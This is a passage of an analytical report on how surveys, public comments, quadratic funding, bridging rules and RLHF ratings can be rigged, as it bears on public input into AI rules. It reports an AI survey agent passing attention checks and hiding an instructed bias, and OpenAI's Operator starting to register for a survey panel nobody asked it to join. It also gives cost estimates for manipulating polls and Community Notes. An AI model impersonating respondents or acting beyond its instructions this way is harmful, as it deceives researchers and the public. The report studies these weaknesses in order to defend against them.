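Idena's puzzles would also be a weaker barrier now. In August 2022, its developers added noise to the photographs to make them harder for AI to recognize, and models have improved greatly since then. Holding a simultaneous test in person can avoid this problem. Computer scientists call this a pseudonym party. People gather in many places at the same time, and each leaves with one token without showing any identification. Nobody can attend two gatherings at once, but people who are ill, working or caring for someone may be unable to attend.

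### Language models that take surveys

Survey companies usually try to catch careless people and crude bots with attention checks, which are questions such as "Select the third answer". Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent to test whether these checks could catch a modern language model. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he gave the agent 20 attention checks 300 times each, and had it play a new invented person every time. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

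The agent also remembered its earlier answers. When it played someone over 65, it said 94% of the time that it owned a home, and it reported spending no hours at children's sports. It never claimed to have visited the moon. Westwood also gave it tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, and the agent declined 97.7% of them.

A one-sentence instruction was enough to bias the agent's answers. When asked about the 2028 presidential election, it chose the Republican 38% of the time without instruction, 97% when told to favor Republicans, and 1% when told to favor Democrats. Its stated party hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans would not have noticed the bias.

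Each survey response cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such responses, which would cost at most about $2.60 in total, could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents.

This calculation leaves out the hard part, getting the agent into the poll. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to open accounts with a survey company and have them selected for the poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he showed only that an agent could complete a survey, not that it could remain in a panel whose managers track people's devices and behavior over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound.

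Joining a survey panel may not always be difficult for an AI agent. The polling firm Morning Consult once asked OpenAI's Operator agent to fill out a survey but forgot to include the link. A few minutes later, Operator was halfway through registering for a well-known online panel.

### How many respondents are machines

Prolific paid for a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text a person probably hadn't written. On Mechanical Turk, about 16% of 400 responses did. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector had caught all 125 AI responses in an earlier check and flagged none of the 124 human ones. Westwood replied that nobody outside the company could verify this, because Prolific had not released the detector to other researchers.

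In October 2026, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published an independent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 ways of detecting AI on 211 people who took a survey in front of a research assistant. Some of the tests were useless because too many humans failed them. The researchers kept the five that worked best and counted how many respondents on seven survey platforms failed at least one.

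| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

The samples had between 76 and 205 people, so small differences between platforms mean little. Some of those who failed may have been real people who pasted in text or looked up answers, but the figures for several platforms are too high to dismiss. Verasight had responded to Westwood in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), assuring customers that solutions existed.

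Suspected AI responses also changed the results. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average on Mechanical Turk was well above the average among people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the suspicious responses. A developer asking the public how AI should behave could easily have the same problem, because nonhuman respondents may be unusually tolerant of AI.

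All but one of the agents that completed the survey without a person's help failed at least one test. The exception, built by an expert who knew all the tests, passed the four it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent would be too slow and expensive to make money.

That is reassuring about people who take surveys for money, but not about people who want to change a rule, who could run 41 such agents for only about $255. Their main difficulties would be learning the tests in advance and getting 41 accounts into the sample. Organizers should therefore keep their tests secret, change them often and try them on real people first.

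### What this means for developers' panels

The way participants were recruited limits how well the panels behind Anthropic's public constitution and OpenAI's survey can keep out duplicate people and language models. Many online panels accept anyone who signs up.

Pew Research Center's *Q&A* describes a safer method. Pew picks home addresses at random, sends letters and doesn't let anyone else enroll. In its example, a fraudster with five AI-run accounts on open panels, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could earn $30,000 a month. On Pew's panel, the same person would have one account and earn about $22. Someone seeking influence might not mind the low pay, but she could still get only one account, and would need to receive a letter first. Westwood also thinks samples drawn from addresses are probably immune to this kind of attack.

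A developer that can't afford this could at least screen an open panel with trap questions. In Mercer's study, 18% of respondents failed at least one, and one in ten said they had been to the International Space Station. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share who said yes to almost everything from 7% to 1%. However, Westwood's agent would have passed these questions, so they are better at catching careless people than at catching language models.

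Screening matters most when a developer wants to hear from particular groups. Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, probably because some researchers are looking for such people. If a developer reserved places for a group its panel struggled to find, impostors could fill many of those places and the final sample would still look balanced.

A real person with one account can also let a language model answer for her. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34% of Prolific respondents admitted using AI for such questions.

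No identity check can prevent participants from using a language model to write their answers. This would be particularly awkward for an AI developer. If a third of the participants in OpenAI's survey used ChatGPT to write the reasons for their rankings, the company would partly be collecting its own model's output about how that model should behave. Interviews by phone or in person would reduce the problem but cost more per participant.

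### False comments and AI personas

Governments have received fake public comments on a larger scale than any AI developer has reported. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

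About 8.5 million comments came from a campaign that the broadband industry paid for. Its contractors were supposed to find people who supported repeal, but many submitted the names and addresses of real people who had never agreed to it. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal submitted more than 7 million comments under invented names. Checking names against an address register might have stopped the student but would have let through many of the industry's comments.

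Neither campaign needed a language model, but in 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program, more than half of the 1,810 the government received. When he asked people to tell his comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss told the government what he had done so that it could disregard his comments. His experiment shows that an attack was possible seven years ago, but it doesn't show that anyone had used one to change a policy.

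In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in the journal Science that one operator will be able to run thousands of AI personas. These personas would keep the same identities for months, join communities, adapt to the people they meet and work together to make an opinion look widespread. The researchers were mostly describing where existing technology could lead, and they did not document a case in which such personas had changed the outcome of a public consultation.

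If personas run by language models build up long, believable histories, checking accounts on the day of a vote will catch fewer of them. Requiring people to enroll in person would keep these personas from voting, but they could still spend months persuading real voters that everyone else had already made up their minds.

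## Whether discounting coordinated support works

Idena's operators controlled real people who had passed every test, and Gitcoin has found fake donors who got through its checks. Some designers have therefore changed how they count support, giving less weight to people who tend to vote or donate together. Another approach leaves the count unchanged but hides the votes, so that vote buyers can't tell whether people voted as they were paid to.

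### Buterin's pairwise discount

In quadratic funding, each pair of donors to a project earns it part of the match. If two people give a and b dollars, their pair earns 2√(ab). In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin proposed multiplying each pair's share by

k = M / (M + T)

T measures how much the two donors' giving overlaps. For each project they both support, the organizers multiply the two donations and take the square root, then add up the results. The organizers also choose the number M. k is close to 1 for two people whose giving overlaps little and close to 0 for two people who give a lot to the same projects.

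Suppose M is $10 and four people each give $10 to a software library. Two of them are friends who also each give $10 to the same four other projects. The other two are strangers who share no other project with anyone in the group. The friends' contributions overlap by $50, so k is 1/6 and their pair adds $3.33 to the library's match. The strangers' contributions overlap by $10, so k is 1/2 and their pair adds $10. The four pairs of one friend and one stranger also add $10 each. The library's total match is $53.33, compared with $120 under the ordinary formula.

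The discount also limits what two rich colluders can take. If they each put $1,000 into a sham project, the ordinary formula adds $2,000, while Buterin's adds $19.80. However much they give, the added amount never exceeds 2M, or $20 here.

A group of n people can take up to n(n − 1)M, which is $900 for 10 colluders and $99,000 for 100. The rule does very little to stop many small fake accounts. If 100 accounts give $1 each to one project, any two overlap by only $1, and the match falls from $9,900 to $9,000. A smaller M would reduce that match further, but it would reduce everyone else's too. Buterin suggested a lower M for accounts with weaker proof of identity, which again makes the result depend on the identity check.

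Gitcoin used the pairwise rule for its official results in Round 7. According to a reply in the *Pairwise coordination subsidies* discussion, its data scientist, Frank Chen, then compared those results with what the ordinary formula would have paid. Most changes were cuts of $100 or less, generally to projects with few donations. The largest differences affected about 15 of the 99 technology projects that received a match, according to a summary in the same discussion. The percentage changes were largest for projects with large average donations, as expected from the formula.

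The comparison doesn't show whether any of the affected donors had colluded. Gitcoin made it because it was considering dropping the rule, which took too much computing to allow live estimates because it compared every donor with every other donor.

### Matching by cluster

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, introduced formulas that take into account the groups people belong to. Gitcoin had trouble identifying those groups. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* reports that only about 20% of Gitcoin's donors had published records of the events they attended or the organizations they had joined. Gitcoin therefore used the donations themselves to define the groups. Everyone who gives to a project belongs to that project's group, and a donor's weight in the group is the share of her donations that went to the project.

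To calculate a project's match, the formula goes through every pair of groups. For each pair, it adds up the weighted donations from people in the first group but not the second, and does the same for people in the second but not the first. It multiplies the two sums, takes the square root, and adds the result to the match.

Suppose two friends each give $10 to the library and $10 to the same wallet app. They belong to the same two groups, so their donations earn the library no matching funds. Now suppose two strangers each give the library $10, and one gives another $10 to a game while the other gives another $10 to a newsletter. Each stranger has a weight of one half in her second group, so the formula takes the square root of $5 × $5, which is $5. It counts the two groups in both orders, so the library earns $10. Under ordinary quadratic funding, either pair would have earned it $20.

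A donor who supports only the library also adds nothing to its match, even if she has never met its other supporters, because they all belong to her only group. Gitcoin later changed its version to count indirect connections between donors, but it still gives donors like her less influence.

The designers arrived at this formula after two others failed. The first reduced a donation whenever the donor had a connection to the other group. Nearly everyone at Gitcoin had some connection to everyone else, so the formula reduced almost every donation and the projects ended up with nearly equal amounts. The second put donors in the same group only if they had supported exactly the same set of projects. Colluders could avoid being grouped together by each adding a tiny donation to a different project.

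That trick costs more under the current formula, because a tiny donation carries a tiny weight. Suppose an attacker has 100 fake accounts that each give $1 to her sham project and $1 to another project, spread evenly across 20 other projects. The formula adds $950 to the sham project, compared with $9,900 under the ordinary rule. The donations to other projects cost her $100, so she still makes money if the pool can pay even a fifth of the match. With 100 other projects, she could get $4,950.

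### What cluster matching changed at Gitcoin

Between late 2023 and the publication of *Fair Decisions through Plurality* in 2025, Gitcoin's platform hosted 38 rounds. Organizers used cluster matching, alone or blended with the ordinary formula, in 32 of them.

In Round 19, which had $600,000 in matching money, cluster matching moved $175,000 from some projects to others. It cut the match of the most suspicious projects by up to 85%, but Gitcoin found that they still received thousands of dollars. Many of them published guides to getting free tokens or rewarded people for completing tasks. More than half of the money moved was in the round for community and education projects, which had looser entry rules. Only 15% was in a round that projects could enter by invitation. Gitcoin concluded that it should deal with such projects by not admitting them.

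Gitcoin also simulated attacks using data from a round with just over 4,000 donors. For each project, the ten largest donors split their real donations among up to 100 accounts each. Under cluster matching, even 1,000 new accounts raised a project's share of the funding by no more than 0.2 percentage points. But accounts that divide up one person's donations probably look alike, which makes them easy for this formula to discount. Gitcoin tried other strategies and acknowledged that some it hadn't tried might work better.

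It also argued that no formula based only on donations can fully solve the problem. Suppose a formula never gives anyone a larger match for splitting her donations between two accounts. Alice and Bob could be two people or two accounts that belong to Charlie, and the donations would look the same either way, so the formula can't give them a larger match than it would give Charlie alone. The same is true of Charlie and the next donor, and so on, until the formula treats all the donors as one person. One person's donations earn no match, so the only formula that fully resists splitting is one that never adds any money.

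The amount of money the formula moved doesn't show how much fraud it stopped. To check whether the money had gone to better projects, a member of Gitcoin's team scored each project's legitimacy from 1 to 5, which Gitcoin called "a hand-wavey approximation". Cluster matching moved money from low-scoring projects to high-scoring ones. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* also reports interviews with eight volunteers who ran rounds, all of whom thought the new formula distributed money better. The interviews are good evidence that organizers liked the results, but the organizers also didn't know which donors had colluded.

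### Agreement between opposing sides

A bridging rule scores a statement higher when people who usually disagree with each other support it. Anthropic used one for its public constitution. It took the share of people in each Polis opinion group who agreed with a statement and multiplied those shares together. If everyone in one group agrees and only 20% of the other group does, the score is 0.20 however large the first group is, so a campaign can't raise it by recruiting another thousand people on its own side.

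This score depends on how Polis divides people into groups. Polis places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, then splits the map into two to five groups. It redraws the map as votes come in, each time starting from the previous version. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations. The recalculation produced the same number of groups as Polis had reported in 70 conversations, more in 33, and fewer in nine.

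Neither number of groups is necessarily right, but the choice could affect which statements pass. A statement with 85% support in each of two groups scores 0.72. If Polis divided the same people into three groups, with 85% support in each, the score would fall to 0.61 even though nobody had changed their vote. A fixed cut-off could then exclude a statement that had passed before.

Polis groups accounts by how they vote, so an attacker can also choose which groups her accounts join. She could have half of them vote like one side and half like the other, then have them all agree with the statement she cares about.

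Hiding a statement might take even fewer accounts. Polis chooses each participant's next statement at random but gives popular statements a better chance. Under the formula Gelauff describes, a statement with ten "agree" votes gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten "disagree" votes. Ten hostile accounts that arrived early could therefore keep a new statement away from most participants. Gelauff didn't test this as an attack. A bug also gave all statements an equal chance between March 2025 and July 2026.

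Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a different bridging rule. Volunteers write notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this rater is. The two f values place the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion, which usually corresponds to politics. i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for its slant. The software fits these values to all past ratings, with a penalty for large values. X shows a note only if its i_n is above about 0.40.

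Suppose half of a note's raters are at −0.4 on the opinion scale and half are at +0.4. Everyone at +0.4 calls the note helpful and everyone at −0.4 calls it unhelpful. A straight line through these ratings has a height of 0.5 in the middle of the scale. Subtracting μ, which is about 0.17, leaves a score of 0.33, so the note stays hidden. Another 800 supporters at +0.4 wouldn't change that, because the line already has a height of 1 there. If 80% of each side had called the note helpful, the score would have been 0.63. (These figures ignore the penalty and any differences in leniency.)

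### How many raters it takes

Someone who wants to promote a note therefore needs accounts that appear to disagree with one another, but may not need many. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used X's public data on notes less than two weeks old to calculate how many ratings from such accounts would push real notes over the threshold. The lower figure in each range assumes accounts with fairly moderate positions, which the researchers managed to create in a simulation. The higher figure allows more extreme positions.

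| Current score of the note | Share of notes that fewer than ten ratings could promote |
|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

Ten ratings would cost an estimated $30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans to verify ten accounts. At that price, an attacker could promote a note that was already close to the threshold, but not one that most people considered bad.

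The figures cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and it requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The authors describe these safeguards but don't measure how many attacks would get past them. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI.

The researchers helped X add another safeguard, which works a little like selection by lot. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes and now calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the second score is too far from the first, X doesn't show the note. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask. If X asked a random 1% of accounts, the attacker would need about 100 times as many, which would raise the cost to about $3,000.

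In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how many raters it takes to suppress notes by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. Some raters marked down every helpful note with a particular slant and otherwise rated honestly. When they made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, and other notes were almost unaffected. When honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

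The 2,150 dishonest raters (20% of 10,750) far outnumbered the ten accounts in *Gaming Consensus*, but they were suppressing thousands of notes at once, while the ten accounts were promoting one. The simulated system also had a filter that removed raters who disagreed with the outcome too often. Once there were enough dishonest raters to change the outcome, the filter no longer removed them.

Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a real attempt at something similar, in which a network supporting Britain's Conservative Party voted down 97% of corrective notes on a set of posts. A high proportion of the notes it targeted lost their helpful rating. That fits the simulation, though some of the notes might have lost that rating anyway.

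The features that stop one-sided campaigns also block good notes. Even with no dishonest raters, the system in Truong and colleagues' simulation failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in how lenient they were. These rates depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people rate, but they suggest that a process that adopts only bridging statements would miss many other good statements.

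A newer design is meant to reduce the weight of bad raters without losing so many good notes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested it by corrupting the ratings of 1,000 people among 172,780 active raters. A third of them voted by ideology, a third at random, and a third rated everything helpful. The model gave the corrupted raters an average weight of 0.475, compared with 1.001 for honest raters. In a random pair of one corrupted and one honest rater, the corrupted one would have the lower weight about 96% of the time. The corrupted raters acted separately, though, and people who plan together could be harder to detect.

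### Votes that nobody can prove

None of these rules would catch a buyer who pays 21 people with nothing in common to change their votes. A secret ballot can help only if voters can't prove how they voted. In an ordinary online vote, a voter could send the buyer a screenshot as proof.

Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) is software that makes such proof worthless. Each voter registers a digital key and uses it to sign an encrypted ballot, which goes onto a public blockchain. Only a coordinator can read the ballots. A voter can also replace her key by sending an encrypted message, and ballots signed with the old key then no longer count.

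Suppose a buyer offers Maria $10 to vote against a rule. She secretly replaces her key, signs a "no" vote with the old one and shows him everything she did to cast it. The coordinator ignores that ballot and counts the "yes" vote signed with her new key. The buyer can see that she sent several messages, but not which one changed her key or which vote counted. If he understands this, he has little reason to pay her. *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective* recommended this system, MACI, for this reason after bribery attempts in that round. *Trust-minimized quadratic matching (clr.fund)* says the designers of clr.fund, a quadratic funding system, also expected bribers to waste their money.

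The coordinator publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof that they follow from the ballots on the blockchain, so it can't miscount or leave out votes without anyone noticing. But the coordinator knows how everyone voted and could tell a vote buyer. If OpenAI ran a vote on ChatGPT's rules and acted as coordinator, participants would have to trust it not to look at who had voted against the company's interests. An outside organization would be a better coordinator, as would several organizations that could read the ballots only by working together.

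Friends can still trade votes when ballots are secret, because they don't need proof of how the other person voted. If Ana believes that Ben will support her rule, hiding his ballot doesn't stop the trade. A buyer can also pay for the result. For example, he could promise every member of a small club $10 if the rule fails, without checking how anyone voted.

MACI protects even less against someone who controls a voter's key from the start, as Idena's operators did. Such an operator could register the keys himself, and a voter who never had her key couldn't secretly replace it. She would have to register in person with a key of her own, and she would have to want to use it.

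Gitcoin's *Case Studies* describes a round in its October 2025 program that used MACI to fund 93 privacy projects. The round collected 7,427 votes despite problems setting up the software. This shows that organizers can run such a vote with many options, but nobody has measured how much bribery it prevented, and ballot secrecy makes that hard to do.

Secret votes can also conflict with other rules. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Voting* (2026) reports that Colorado legislators used quadratic voting to rank spending bills, and that in January 2024 a court found their anonymous voting conflicted with the state's open meetings laws. That objection is weaker for a public-input process, because ordinary participants don't represent anyone else. A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check secret votes for suspicious patterns, as they can with donations on Gitcoin. The coordinator could apply a pairwise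 discount before publishing the totals and prove that the calculation was correct, but the public would have to trust that the people who lost influence deserved to lose it.

### Honest groups that look like colluders

When Buterin proposed his discount, another forum member asked about people who cared about climate change and always supported climate projects. The formula would treat them as a coordinated group even if they had never met. Buterin conceded that his rule "discriminates against genuinely strong preferences" more than ordinary quadratic funding does. He thought this was often good, because close-knit groups can already raise money among themselves and so need less help. He also expected climate projects to attract donors from many different backgrounds, who would overlap less.

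His argument is reasonable for funding but weaker for votes on AI. A community can pay for its own software library, but disabled users who organize still need the developer to change how ChatGPT behaves.

The discount can reverse the result that quadratic voting was supposed to produce. To apply it to votes, organizers take the square root of the funding that the same credits would earn. In the earlier example, without the discount, 200 disabled users who each spent 100 credits on the accessibility rule beat 800 opponents who each spent four, by 2,000 votes to 1,600.

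Suppose the organizers use Buterin's discount with M set to 10 credits. Any two supporters overlap by 100 credits, so k is about 0.09. If any two opponents agree on 12 of the other 24 rules, they overlap by 52 credits, and k is about 0.16. The rule now fails by about 645 to 618, even though nobody coordinated. If M were 100, it would pass by about 1,418 to 1,298. An organizer who saw the votes before setting M could therefore decide whether the rule passes.

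Gitcoin's users had the same problem. In Round 20, a project called BerryLab ranked 20th in its category by donations but 46th by matching money. Its representative said it had about 650 donations worth $1,600, yet received less than a project with about 90 donations worth $200. Another project, ICDevs, drew most of its supporters from outside the Ethereum community. Although more than 80% of its donors passed the identity check, it had one of the lowest matches relative to donations. Umar Khan, who led Gitcoin's data work, suggested that its supporters' choices of other projects might not have been diverse enough, according to Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results*.

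Joel Miller, who designed the formula with Weyl and others, replied that Gitcoin had to balance popularity, resistance to fake accounts and convenience for users, and that there was no single right answer. He offered to adjust the formula if the community wanted popular projects to get more. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) advises organizers not to use cluster matching in tight-knit groups and warns that it may disadvantage new projects. *Leveling the Field* also suggests blending the results of cluster matching with those of ordinary quadratic funding.

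One volunteer interviewed for *Fair Decisions through Plurality* pointed out that several people may watch the same projects for years and independently conclude that the same few are the best. The formula then reduces their influence because they agree, a problem that blending would lessen but not solve. Gitcoin has never measured how often this happens, since it would need to know which donors had actually coordinated.

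Colluders also have an advantage over honest groups because they know which patterns the formula discounts. An attacker can tell her accounts to support a variety of other projects, while honest donors usually give to whatever they like. Even Buterin's simpler rule has this weakness. A forum member pointed out that two conspirators could avoid donating to the same project and instead persuade strangers to support their sham projects. Buterin agreed, and doubted that any mechanism could distinguish a project that helps people from one that has tricked them into thinking it does.

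### Matching the tool to the coordination

| Tool | What it reduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise discount | Large sums from a few people who back the same things | Many small accounts that overlap very little |
| Cluster matching | Crowds that support only one project, and accounts that copy one another | Accounts that spread their support around |
| Bridging rule | Campaigns by one side, however large | Accounts that pose as opponents, and minorities that block |
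| MACI | Bribes that depend on proof of a vote | Trades between friends, and buyers who hold the keys |

For a vote on AI rules, MACI with an independent coordinator harms honest groups least, because it doesn't reduce anyone's influence. It makes sense wherever an outsider has enough at stake to pay for votes. A bridging rule suits a short list of principles that most people should be able to accept, as in Anthropic's experiment. It works much less well for a proposal that matters mainly to a minority, because a hostile group on one side can block the proposal.

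The pairwise and cluster formulas are more useful as warnings than as ways to count votes. A developer could announce the formula and its settings beforehand, count the votes with and without the discount, and investigate only the rules on which the two results differ. The developer would then investigate the accessibility rule and might find 200 real people who wanted the same thing.

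## Whether rigged input changes what a model does

Even if an attacker gets past every check and a public-input process ends up favoring a rule that few real people want, that result alone doesn't change the model's behavior. If the developer treats the result as advice, its staff have to accept the rule before anything changes. If the developer trains directly on people's ratings, the false ones may affect the model without anyone having read them.

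### Advice that a company can turn down

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people, who ranked answers to prompts, and it treated the results as advice. It adopted some of the resulting proposals for the Model Spec, deferred others, and set the rest aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its reviewers considered risks that the survey data couldn't show, such as whether a more permissive rule would let people use ChatGPT for mass manipulation. They also asked whether the model could reliably tell what a user intended. The more authority a rule has in the Model Spec, the less likely OpenAI is to change it in response to public input.

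An attacker who wanted ChatGPT to write targeted political propaganda would therefore have to rig the survey and then get the rule past reviewers who were looking for that danger. This is a strong reason to keep public input advisory. Review offers less protection against a rule that looks harmless, such as telling the model to present an industry's side of a dispute first.

Reviewers can also block changes that real participants want. For example, OpenAI could call a rule infeasible if it would cost the company money. OpenAI released the survey data and explained why it hadn't adopted some changes, so outsiders can check part of its reasoning. But it didn't show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misread what they wanted. A participant whose view was left out would have trouble finding out whether the reviewers, the drafters or the other participants were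 responsible.

### Whoever writes the questions

OpenAI's choice of prompts and candidate answers limited what the survey could find. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues explain that the prompts covered 12 principles from the Model Spec that people could plausibly disagree about. Participants who objected to another part of the document had no prompt on which to show it. A model produced the candidate answers by listing several points of view and then writing answers to match them, so participants could not rank a point of view first if the model had left it out.

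For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and they could still write and rate their own. Language models then removed unclear, contradictory or irrelevant criteria, which left about 15,000 for 986 prompts. The researchers also made a shorter version of the data, using language models and human review to keep up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

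The longer version has the opposite problem, because it can give one person a lot of weight. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants never saw one another's criteria, so a criterion that someone wrote herself had only her rating, and if she rated it 10, its weight was 10. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average also has a weight of 10, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. OpenAI released these scores as a research tool for comparing models. If a developer used the same formula for training, one fake account could give its own criterion as much weight as 16 moderately enthusiastic people could give a ready-made one.

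The 80% agreement between the participants and the Model Spec also depended on how one model, GPT-5 Thinking, interpreted the document. OpenAI says this model was already trained on human preference data, which probably affected its interpretation. For example, it might have resolved a vague sentence the way most people would like, hiding a disagreement. The automated process for drafting changes relied on the same model, and OpenAI says a different one could have produced different results.

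Organizers have similar power on Polis, the platform Anthropic used for its public constitution. Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations, most of them unrelated to AI. The organizers typically wrote 23 statements before voting began, and in one case 142. In 61% of the conversations, they added more after voting started. About half used strict moderation, which hides every new statement until an organizer approves it.

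In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify, organizers rejected 45% of the 37,366 statements that participants submitted. The platform doesn't tell participants whether an organizer has rejected their statement. Many rejections were probably reasonable, since people submit duplicates and nonsense. Gelauff found that statements rejected after receiving at least ten votes hadn't drawn significantly more disagreement than other statements, but more people had passed on them. This suggests that organizers were removing confusing statements more than unpopular ones. There is no such evidence for statements that organizers rejected before anyone could vote.

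An organizer who wanted a particular result would therefore have little need for fake accounts. Outsiders would struggle to prove what had happened, because Polis's exported data doesn't record when an organizer rejected a statement or what each participant saw. Ordinary participants can cheat too, because Polis recognizes people mainly by a browser cookie, and someone who deletes it can return as a new person. Gelauff excluded two other conversations because of doubts about the integrity of their votes.

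### What one dishonest rater can do

A developer could train a model directly on people's ratings, as in RLHF, instead of drafting rules. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that two versions of RLHF designed for raters who disagree with one another are not strategyproof, which means that a rater can sometimes get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences.

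One of the two methods looks for the behavior with the greatest total benefit. Suppose Dana cares only about how direct an answer is, and Eli cares only about how warm it is. Answer A scores 0.5 for directness and 0.5 for warmth, while answer B scores 0.75 for directness and 0 for warmth. Dana can get answer B, her favorite, by pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes directness.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
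|---|---|---|
| Benefit to Dana | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Benefit to Eli | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Dana's benefit according to her false ratings | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if Dana lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The model learns to give answer A if Dana and Eli are both honest, but answer B if Dana lies. By lying, Dana gains 0.25 and Eli loses 0.5.

The method estimates these numbers from how often Dana picks one answer over another. Under the usual formula, if she picks an answer with probability p, the estimated difference in value is log(p / (1 − p)). Someone who picks the colder answer 73% of the time seems to value it 1 point more, and someone who picks it 99% of the time seems to value it 4.6 points more. A rater can therefore exaggerate her preference by picking the same answer more consistently than her real opinions would lead her to.

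Kleine Buening and colleagues also constructed a case in which one rater disagrees with all the others and claims to care strongly about something that nobody, including her, cares about. The total benefit falls almost to zero, even though nearly the maximum was possible. The method therefore has no guaranteed limit on the damage. Because the researchers chose the case for its bad outcome and ran no experiments, it doesn't show how much one dishonest rater among 1,000 would usually change.

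### What it costs to make lying pointless

A strategyproof method, under which nobody could gain by lying, would have serious problems. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that strategyproof voting rules are very restricted. Kleine Buening and colleagues use their work to show that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof version of RLHF must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. With k raters, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case.

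The researchers settle for a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, such as warmth, and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last one claims a weight of 100 instead, the average jumps from 3 to 22, but the median stays at 3. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then picks the behavior with the best worst-case result.

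This works only if the model can combine features in any proportion, for instance by becoming more direct without becoming less warm. Dana and Eli's choice between two fixed answers doesn't meet that condition. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, and leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the loss compared with the best possible behavior is at most about

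√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons each rater makes. The first term shrinks as more people take part, but the second one grows. To keep the second term the same with twice as many raters, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total. The most anyone can gain by lying also shrinks as n grows, but only by half for each fourfold increase.

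The median also disadvantages people who care a lot about something most others ignore. If 200 disabled users give accessibility a weight of 10 and 800 other people give it a weight of 0, the average is 2 but the median is 0. The model would learn to ignore accessibility, which quadratic voting was supposed to prevent. The first term in the formula depends on the median being close to the average, which is not the case in this example.

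The median doesn't replace an identity check either. It limits what a person can gain by lying from one account, but someone with enough accounts can move the median wherever they like.

Developers could instead try to find dishonest raters, but preferences have no correct answers to check them against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing raters with an expert works poorly because a rater who disagrees may simply want something else. It recommends checking whether each rater's answers are consistent. That should catch the raters the paper studies, who are tired or clicking at random, but it would do little against Dana, because her strategy is to be very consistent.

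### Votes that move a leaderboard

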